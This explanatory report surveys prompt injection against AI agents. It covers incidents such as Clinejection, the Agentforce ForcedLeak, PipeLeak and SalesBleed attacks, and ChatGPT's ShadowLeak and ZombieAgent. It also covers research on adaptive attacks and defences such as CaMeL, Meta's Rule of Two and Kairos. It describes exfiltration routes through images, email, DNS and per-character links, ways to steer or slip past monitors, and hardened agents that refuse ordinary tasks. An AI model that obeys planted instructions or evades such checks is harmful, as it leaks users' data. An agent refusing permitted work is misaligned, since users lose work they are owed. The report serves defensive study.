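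The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on it. He published the flaw in *Clinejection* on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline then tried to replace its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm. The page it checked afterwards showed no active tokens, although the exposed token still worked.

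On 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish an unauthorized update to Cline's command-line version. Its only functional change was a command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate autonomous agent that users had not asked for. Cline withdrew the update after about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity said the update was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

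The attacker compromised Cline's release process, but nobody has published proof that they got the token through prompt injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) claims that the attacker "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the workflow by then, so the attacker must have used the flaw earlier or obtained the token another way.

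Rizwan is more careful, explaining how someone could have taken the token through the workflow and reporting that a third party used it, but not describing the theft itself. He also credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes this the most likely route. The hostile issue title, or logs showing the nightly job sending out its secrets, would confirm it.

The known harm was small. Rizwan reports that nobody took user data, and Endor Labs, another security company, rated the overall impact low because the update did not start OpenClaw's background service. But the attacker could have put malware in the update instead, so it was mainly the attacker's choice of what to install that limited the damage, rather than Cline's defences.

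### Why confirmed losses are scarce

None of these cases includes a measured loss from prompt injection. Cline's false update was downloaded 4,000 times, but that figure doesn't measure losses, and some of the downloads may have been by automated systems. Zenity does not estimate the cost of the computing capacity that intruders used, and that case did not involve prompt injection. The lack of measured losses could mean that attackers seldom use prompt injection, that victims don't notice it, or that they notice but don't report it.

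Attackers have had good reasons to prefer other methods. Google notes that they consider whether an attack is worth the effort, that prompt injection used to be difficult, and that the systems it hijacked often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably. Mandiant's investigations show that stolen passwords and deceptive phone calls already work well. Google expects more prompt injection attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work.

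Decoys could test this explanation if they resembled the targets of the published attacks. Researchers could give an assistant a realistic mailbox, customer records and a public contact form, then count the hostile messages that arrive. If hundreds of such mailboxes received almost none in a year, attacks are probably rare, at least against ordinary companies. This test would miss highly targeted attacks, such as a spy sending one email to a chosen executive.

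Poor detection is just as plausible. An employee targeted through EchoLeak would have seen almost nothing, and an attack through a signed-in assistant looks like normal activity by that employee. The Cline attacker published an update in a public registry, where anyone could see it, but someone who copied a customer's prices from a sales assistant would leave no public trace. Even in Cline's case, the nightly workflows showed signs of trouble before the false update appeared.

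Companies that have kept their assistants' past contexts could search them for planted instructions to find attacks they missed. Companies could also put false passwords in the records an assistant can read. If someone later tried one, the company would know that the record had leaked, but it would need the logs to tell whether the assistant was responsible.

A company with no legal duty to report an incident may prefer to fix it privately, but it might still tell its insurer or hire investigators. Anonymous totals from insurers and incident-response firms could therefore reveal cases that never became public. If those totals were also close to zero, underreporting would explain little of the shortage of public cases. A sudden rise in disclosures after a new reporting duty took effect would suggest that companies had been withholding incidents, unless attacks had risen at the same time.

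The surveys suggest that few people are seriously trying to steal data through crude attacks on public web pages. Public evidence does not show whether attacks through email and internal documents are rare or undetected, because outsiders cannot search a company's mailboxes.

Searching the records of a random sample of companies would help show how common compromises are. If investigators searched 300 companies' records and found no compromise, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of companies had suffered one, assuming the search never missed any. If the search missed half, the limit would rise to about 2%. Investigators could estimate the share it misses by planting harmless injections in some of the records beforehand and counting how many the search finds.

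## Do fixes last?

Between July 2025 and June 2026, three security companies each showed how a stranger could steal customer records through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. All three attacks began with a public sales form. Salesforce's fixes mainly blocked the routes the data left by. The agents could still take instructions from the form, so the next attack only needed a different way to get the data out.

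### Three attacks through a sales form

Agentforce can do much the same job as the sales assistant described earlier. Salesforce's standard Web-to-Lead feature puts an enquiry form on a company's website and copies the answers into the company's customer records. An employee can then ask an Agentforce agent about the new enquiry.

In July 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that a stranger could put instructions for the agent in the form's description field. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the field accepts up to 42,000 characters, far more than most enquiries need. Willison's *ForcedLeak* reproduces Noma's text, a numbered list of questions. The list starts with harmless questions, including one about mixing colours, then asks for the email addresses in the records, and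 finally for an image whose web address contains the answer. When an employee asked about the enquiry, the agent worked through the list as well.

As with Copilot, a content security policy limited the sites from which the browser could load images. But one domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. The browser then sent the data to that domain, which the policy still allowed. The Hacker News gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10.

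Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. The list was the more useful fix because it also covered addresses nobody had yet tried to abuse. Salesforce described it as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection" and did not claim it would stop an agent from obeying instructions in the form.

The next attack, PipeLeak, did not need a web address. Capsule Security, which published it in April 2026, showed that a single form submission could make an agent look up many customer records and email them to the attacker. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual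 approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Approval would have stopped this theft, but an optional setting protects only the customers who turn it on. Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times.

Zenity found the third attack, SalesBleed, which again started with Web-to-Lead and got past the list of trusted addresses. It used the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. Before a browser contacts a website, it looks up the domain in DNS, and the lookup reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. If stolen data is written into the domain name, an attacker who owns the domain can read it from the lookup, even if no page or image loads. Salesforce's software should have removed the attacker's address from the agent's answer, but two components read addresses differently, so an address could pass the check and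 still cause a lookup.

| Attack | Way out | Reported to Salesforce | Fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Image from an expired domain | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| PipeLeak | The agent's own email | Before April 2026 | No date given | 15 April 2026 |
| SalesBleed | DNS lookup | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

In its demonstration, Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes, but it says an attacker could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that repairing the address check resolved the problem. The list from 2025 was still useful after the repair, and probably more reliable than before, but the agent still treated text from the form the same way.

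Salesforce's list made one kind of theft harder. ForcedLeak took a cheap domain, whereas SalesBleed required someone to study how Agentforce processed addresses. PipeLeak shows that theft did not become harder across the whole product, because it relied on sending email, which a sales agent is built to do.

Capsule also found a similar flaw in agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A comment in a SharePoint form could make an agent email customer data to an outsider. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but didn't stop the email. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too.

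### ChatGPT and the addresses it could open

OpenAI went through a similar sequence with ChatGPT. In September 2025 Radware, which sells network security products, described ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The victim had connected Gmail and asked the agent to research their inbox, where one email contained hidden instructions. The agent collected personal details from other emails, added them to the end of the attacker's web address and opened the resulting link. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it on its own network.

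OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from altering web addresses. The agent could open an address exactly as it appeared in an email, but could not add data to it. In January 2026 Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack that got around this rule with a set of fixed addresses, one for each letter and digit. To send a password, the agent opened the addresses in the order that spelled it, and the attacker read the password from the server's log.

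The ban controlled what each request contained, but the agent could still choose which request to make, and that choice also carries information. Choosing one of 36 addresses fixed in advance reveals log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. Two addresses would be enough to send one bit per visit. The ban still helped a little, because a 20-character password now took 20 requests instead of one, and a burst of odd requests is easier to notice.

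OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appeared in a public index or the user had supplied them. This rule is stronger than the ban on alterations because it stops the attacker from choosing the set of addresses.

### Closing an exit or removing the cause

A vendor can stop a particular data theft by blocking the route the data would take out of the system, even if the model still follows planted instructions. Unlike asking the model to be careful, the block works however the attacker words the instructions, provided the software enforces it correctly.

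But blocking exits protects the data only if the vendor finds all of them. Email, images, links, calendar entries and DNS lookups have all served as exits in the cases so far, and a new feature can add another. Zenity traces image-based data theft to a demonstration Rehberger gave against Bing in June 2023 and considers the technique still relevant more than two years later. Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of it and expected more variants in other popular agents.

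Some patches for ordinary software also fail, and attackers often find another way to exploit a flaw the vendor thought it had fixed. But prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no complete fix yet, so a vendor can only reduce how often the model follows planted instructions or design the system to limit the harm when it does.

### Why a low average can mislead

Vendors and researchers usually measure the first of these approaches by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. A rate measured on a fixed collection of attacks describes average-case security. Worst-case security is how well the system resists the best attack anyone can find. Average-case figures suit accidents, which don't adapt to precautions, but an attacker can try many wordings and use only the one that works.

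In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both the average and the worst case on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. For the average, they inserted five kinds of prewritten attack into the data that the agents read. For the worst case, they used two automated searches in which one language model wrote an injection, the agent ran, and another model scored how close the agent had come to the attacker's goal. The first model then rewrote the injection and tried again, up to about 250 times per task. One search, called TAP, explored a tree of rewrites and dropped the weak branches. The other, a genetic search, kept a varied pool of injections and generated new ones from it.

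| Model | Defence | Prewritten attacks | TAP search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 13.48% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 17.71% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 47.29% | 50% | 92.5% |
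| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 5% | 10% |

The three named defences all train a model to resist injections. On Qwen3.6-27B, prewritten attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against SecOPD (0.52%) and PIPETTE (0.48%). The genetic search then revealed a large difference between them, hijacking the SecOPD model on 12 of 40 tasks and the PIPETTE model on two.

Comparing figures across a row is less reliable than comparing them down a column, because the prewritten attacks ran on 420 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, while the searches ran on only 40. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected small model. Some of SecOPD's rise from 0.52% to 30% may therefore come from tasks that are harder to defend, not from the search.

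Built-in protection sometimes achieves little. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by their source, yet the genetic search hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. The search hijacked the much weaker Llama model on only seven, but that is probably not evidence of better security, since Llama completed just 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. A model that often fails at the user's task will often fail at the attacker's too, so a company that upgrades to a more capable model could increase its exposure to attacks.

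### Twelve defences against attackers who knew them

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

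The defences worked in four ways:

- Some changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text as data, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it.
- Others trained the model, as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do, to favour the real instructions.
- Filters such as PromptGuard and PIGuard scanned the input for injections.
- DataSentinel and MELON ran a hidden test. MELON, for example, runs the agent again with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the outside text probably caused them.

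The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence. When they could see a model's internal calculations, they could use them to adjust the attack text towards the wording most likely to work. They also trained models to write attacks, and ran the genetic search that He and colleagues later borrowed. Human attackers did better still, beating every defence they faced in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

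These conditions favoured the attacker. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees no score and no record of what the assistant did, and may lose access after too many suspicious messages. A few of the defences also targeted jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The 90% figure therefore does not predict how often a real email will succeed, but it is good evidence that the original near-zero rates reflected weak tests, because the defences had not changed.

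An attacker can recreate some of those conditions by buying the same product and practising on it in private. The victim would then receive only the finished attack.

### What competitions and developers report

Public competitions test products more realistically, because many people attack recent models for money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

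The seventeenfold difference shows that training can help a great deal. But it compares success rates per attempt, averaged over skilled and unskilled attackers, so it doesn't measure the chance that a determined person eventually succeeds.

An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a set of strong attacks developed by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with 100. The competing models in the same comparison did worse. Anthropic has released several models since, so these are not the rates for its current products, but they are unusually useful because most published figures cover only a single attempt.

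### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% success rate gives the following:

| Independent attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A public form can easily receive 500 messages. If each were an attempted attack, keeping the chance of any success below 1% would require a success rate of about one in 50,000 per attempt. Developers rarely run enough tests to confirm a rate that low.

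Attack attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next, but real attempts often aren't independent. In Anthropic's figures, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, attacks would succeed 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. This is probably because the test mixed easy situations, where attacks quickly succeeded, with hard ones, where further attempts kept failing.

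A 1% average could even mean that one company in 100 has a set-up that is always vulnerable to the attack, while the other 99 are safe from it. An attacker who sent the same email 500 times to one company chosen at random would then still have only a 1% chance of success, but sending it once to each of 500 companies would reach about five victims. Because the average doesn't show how the risk is distributed, a company can learn its own risk only by testing its own installation.

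Attempts are also not independent when the attacker or defender learns from them, and the formula leaves out both effects. The automated searches do better than repetition because each failure helps to choose the next wording, so the chance of success can rise as the search continues. Defenders can lower that chance by blocking the sender. If the company does so after noticing the first 20 strange enquiries, the attacker never makes the other 480.

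### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers commonly harden a model by attacking it automatically, keeping the attacks that work and training the model to resist them. OpenAI and Google both use this approach, according to He and colleagues. In an experiment, the researchers found that a better attack tool does not always produce a safer model, even though it supplies more examples to train on.

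The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's injections, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks that had not appeared in training, and recorded the highest hijacking rate of the three.

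The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with a worst-case rate of 47.5% against 27.5%. That is 19 tasks against 11.

He and colleagues think the larger collection contained too many versions of the same few tricks. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

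To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies, then had another model score how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. As each method collected more injections, RL-Hammer's score soon stopped rising, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell. This suggests that most of the later injections added little new, at least by this measure.

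PIPETTE gives the attack tool an extra reward for a working attack that the existing list of strategies does not cover. With this change, it collected 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and the model trained on them had a worst-case rate of 20%. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, and its effect seems to depend on how many different strategies it contains.

#### How much weight the result can bear

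The gap of eight tasks comes from one of four comparisons. The researchers repeated the test with a Llama model and with a simpler training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour. The larger collection also did worse in two of the other three comparisons, but by only one or two tasks out of 40, and it did better by one task in the last. The evidence that more attacks can fail to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

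The explanation is also provisional. PISmith and RL-Hammer differed in how many attacks they sampled at each step, as well as in how varied the attacks were. A model scored the variety, and nobody has checked its scores against human judgement. He and colleagues say they have not shown that a lack of variety is the only cause.

PIPETTE's results call for similar care, because its inventors ran the tests. The searches adjusted their attacks based on the agents' responses, but they had no instructions designed to beat PIPETTE, and a small model wrote the attacks. These attacks were not fully adaptive by the stricter definition. Several of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had looked just as strong before anyone designed an attack for them. The researchers also ran only one round of attack and training, which cannot reveal weaknesses that the training introduced.

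Hardening can also make an agent less useful, which an attack success rate does not measure. An agent that stops whenever anything looks suspicious is hard to hijack, but it may also stop at an ordinary client email that contains a request. Before training, the Llama model completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks. After it was trained to copy recorded examples built from RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 15. PIPETTE avoided this loss on the same model by judging the agent's individual words as well as the final result. That agent completed 40 tasks. A vendor that reports fewer successful attacks should therefore also report how many ordinary tasks its agent still completes.

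## Can a system be designed so that a hijacked model does little harm?

Developers who can't stop a model from following planted instructions can still limit what an attacker gains. They assume the attacker already controls the model and restrict what the rest of the software lets the model reach or do. If the sales assistant's software cannot send one customer's prices to another, the wording of a hostile enquiry matters much less. Filters and training don't offer the same assurance, because adaptive attacks beat most of the defences of this kind that researchers tested.

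In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they depend on current models. They ask instead which narrower agents could be useful and still resist attack. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

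### How CaMeL works

The most discussed design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models, a planner that sees the user's request and directs the tools, and a reader that handles emails and web pages but has no tools.

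*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw that CaMeL's designers found in Willison's idea. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Although hidden text in the notes can't call a tool, it can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner's own email step then sends the document to the attacker.

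CaMeL closes this gap by tracking every value:

1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the reader, which returns an answer in a fixed format, such as an email address. The program stores the answer as a variable, and the planner never sees it.
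4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so it is tagged as untrusted. The policy for sending email can block such an address or require the user's approval. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar example in a formal language. In that example, the injected text could not change the email's subject or body, which the planner had written, and the recipient's address stayed marked as untrusted.

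Information-flow control restricts where data may go according to where it came from, so the software doesn't have to recognise an attack. Security specialists developed it decades before language models.

### The sales assistant under CaMeL

Suppose the company gives its assistant a standing request to answer each new enquiry and quote agreed prices to existing customers. The planner can write the program before any enquiry arrives. A stranger then submits a message with instructions to look up a competitor and email its prices to the stranger.

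| Step in the program | What the stranger's text can change | What a policy can require |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the sender's company | The reader returns the competitor's name | No check yet, but the name carries an untrusted tag |
| Look up the customer record | The lookup uses the false name | The company has confirmed that the sender belongs to that customer |
| Write the reply | The reader inserts a false price or an insult | Ordinary code copies the price from the record |
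| Send the reply | The reader supplies the stranger's address | Data from a record goes only to the address stored in that record |

The stranger's message can't add a second lookup or a new email, because the program contains neither. The policies block the theft at the lookup, or at the email if the company got the lookup rule wrong. The message can still influence the reply's wording, because a model that has read the message has to write the reply. The company can avoid having that model write the price, but it can't do the same for every sentence.

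### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

He and colleagues tested PIPETTE on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases with an injected attack. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on this benchmark, with comparable performance on the tasks. In *KAIROS* (2026), Hempel, Loose and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves with its policies switched on. They confirmed the security result but found a much larger loss of usefulness.

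| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

Hempel and colleagues were testing their own rival to CaMeL, and they ran each configuration only once. They had nobody to approve the actions CaMeL blocked, so a legitimate email that needed one click counted as a failure. With a user there to approve actions, CaMeL would probably complete more tasks than it did in these tests.

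Approval would not help with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. An agent diagnosing a fault has to read one log before it knows which file to open next, but CaMeL's planner has to finish its program before the agent reads anything. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents another competing defence, cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed.

### Attacks that CaMeL leaves open

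CaMeL protects the choice of actions better than it protects their content. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. The planner also treats the user's entire request as trusted, so an attack succeeds if the user pastes in hostile text from a website.

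An attacker can also exploit choices that the planner leaves open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner couldn't see the screen, so it had to write branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo.

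The researchers then built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The program's routine for dismissing such notices clicked on it, which took the agent to the attacker's website. They call this branch steering, because the attacker only chose among actions already in the approved plan. A policy on email recipients works because sending an email has a clear meaning, but the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen.

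Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, and versions of their attacks got past both. One defence compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to check the first.

CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires its agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. The agent breaks this rule by failing to make a call, so checking individual calls can't detect the violation. The paper's extension to CaMeL converts the planner's program into a diagram of its possible paths and checks all of them before any tool runs. If one path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

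### Meta's Rule of Two

Most companies will not build an interpreter, but they can apply a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent have no more than two in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should have human supervision or some other reliable check.

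The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft. By counting any change as the third property, it also covers an agent that deletes records without sending anything out. The company could bring the sales assistant within the rule in three ways:

| Property removed | The resulting assistant |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It answers only messages from senders the company trusts |
| Private data | It answers anyone, but knows only the public price list |
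| Changes and outside communication | It writes drafts, and a salesperson sends them |

The first version is less safe than it looks if a trusted customer forwards text from someone else. The last version works only if the software has no other way to send data out. Meta warns that the rule does not cover lesser harms, such as false information in an answer, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

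An agent's permissions can also change during a task. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The practitioner guide *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends that programmers do something similar manually. One session examines the code and writes a research plan, a separate session with only web access carries it out, and a later session uses the results to fix the code. The programmer reads each document before passing it on. Otherwise, the results file could carry an attacker's instructions from the web into the session that can change the code.

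### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to restrict an agent. CaMeL is an example of the one they call code-then-execute.

| Pattern | The restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong item picked, if the attacker writes the request |
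| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as an email's body |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The planner passes on the reader's results without seeing them | Corrupt those results |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program in advance | Corrupt the values the program handles |
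| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

How well a design pattern protects a system depends on the tools the system can use. If a file assistant commits to a plan with one command for finding files and another for moving them, hostile text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Map-reduce would be safer here, because the model reading a file could only answer whether that file belonged in a folder.

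The researchers judge that an email assistant would lose little usefulness by following fixed plans, since an incoming email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. They give examples to support this but did not measure it. Their judgment fits a request to tell colleagues about a holiday better than a request to do whatever a client's email asks.

### Kairos enforces limits outside the agent

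CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, which a customer can't do with a closed commercial product. Kairos, built by Hempel and colleagues, leaves the agent unchanged. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and places a monitor at the boundary, which every change to the working files and every network request must cross. These look the same there whether they come from a tool call or a script the agent wrote, so the agent can't bypass the monitor by writing its own program.

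In Kairos, a policy first checks whether the operator has forbidden an action, then whether its important values, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether any sensitive data may go to its destination. The policy releases an action that passes these checks and refuses one that breaks an explicit rule. Kairos holds everything else and, where it can, lets the agent keep working. A held file change goes into a copy that only the agent sees, and a held request gets a stand-in reply.

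The delay gives Kairos more evidence. In the paper's example, a coding agent follows a set-up guide's instruction to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so Kairos holds the change. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, but the policy blocks it. A separate language model, called the oracle, then reviews the sequence of events and discards the hook.

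| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

AutoDojo is the hardest of these tests, because an automated attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacker's only feedback is whether each attempt worked, so someone who had studied the oracle would probably succeed more than 8.8% of the time. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated that instruction as permission.

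Kairos slows the agent very little. It adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a web request, and on ordinary AgentDojo tasks the oracle increases the number of tokens by 17.7%. Kairos interferes more when the agent is under attack on open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of users' tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without it, because later steps often needed something Kairos was holding.

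These results do not yet show how well Kairos protects a real machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that showed it named tool calls. At the boundary of a real machine, it would see only files and requests, which reveal less about the agent's purpose. Kairos also recognises a value's origin by comparing text, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. If a hijacked agent encoded a password before sending it, the comparison would fail to match it. Hempel and colleagues exclude such disguises from their threat model, although Guan used encoding to get keys past GitHub's scanner.

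They guarantee only that no change or request gets out until the monitor releases it. This holds however the agent behaves, as long as the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly. Whether the monitor releases the right things depends on the policy and the oracle, a model that reads hostile text.

### Human approval and habitual consent

CaMeL, the Rule of Two and most commercial agents rely on a person to decide when the software can't. A careful person can catch a wrong recipient or a strange request. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that non-programmers can't understand many commands. Even a vigilant reader can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

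Results from Kairos suggest that approval could quickly become a habit. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, its policy released 83% of actions without requesting approval, and the oracle approved all but one of the rest. A person in the oracle's place would have been right to approve almost every request, and after several hundred correct approvals, few people would read the next request closely. Willison notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt, who knows phishing tricks well, fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag.

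Designers can keep human approval useful by asking for it rarely and only for actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by the worst thing it can complete before someone else has to decide. In its example, an agent that pays invoices tries to renew a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but renewal commits the company to a new contract. Routine invoices should go through without approval, so that a request to approve a contract stands out.

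### What the restrictions cost, and who uses them

Restrictions prevent agents from completing some tasks and also increase computing time. According to Hempel and colleagues, CaMeL's developers report that it needs about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues found that their screen-reading version used 1.88 times as many tokens in total. Fides, a Microsoft design that also tracks labels on data but plans one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the whole history at every step.

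The same study reports that its protected agent retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. For that figure, the agent had five attempts at each of 109 tasks, and a task counted as done if any attempt worked. The tasks were apparently the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt, which matters more to a user who wants a document formatted once.

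Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. They also explain why benchmarks can overstate the usefulness of restrictive designs. In most benchmarks, the user's request contains everything the agent needs to choose its actions, so a defence can ignore instructions in files and web pages with little effect on its score. But real users give agents tasks that depend on those instructions, such as following a configuration file or acting on what a report says.

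Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them current. For the sales assistant, the policies must specify who may see each field of a customer record, and many companies have never written those rules down. Willison, after two decades in application security, admits that he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the interpreter's use of Python, whose flexible features make a program's behaviour harder to check, and recommends a small language designed for security.

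Shipped products use parts of these designs. ChatGPT's rule on opening links resembles Meta's advice to open only addresses from trusted sources. In 2025, Google's Gemini kept its planner separate from its calendar and home agents, but it lacked CaMeL's quarantine, so the planner still read hostile meeting titles.

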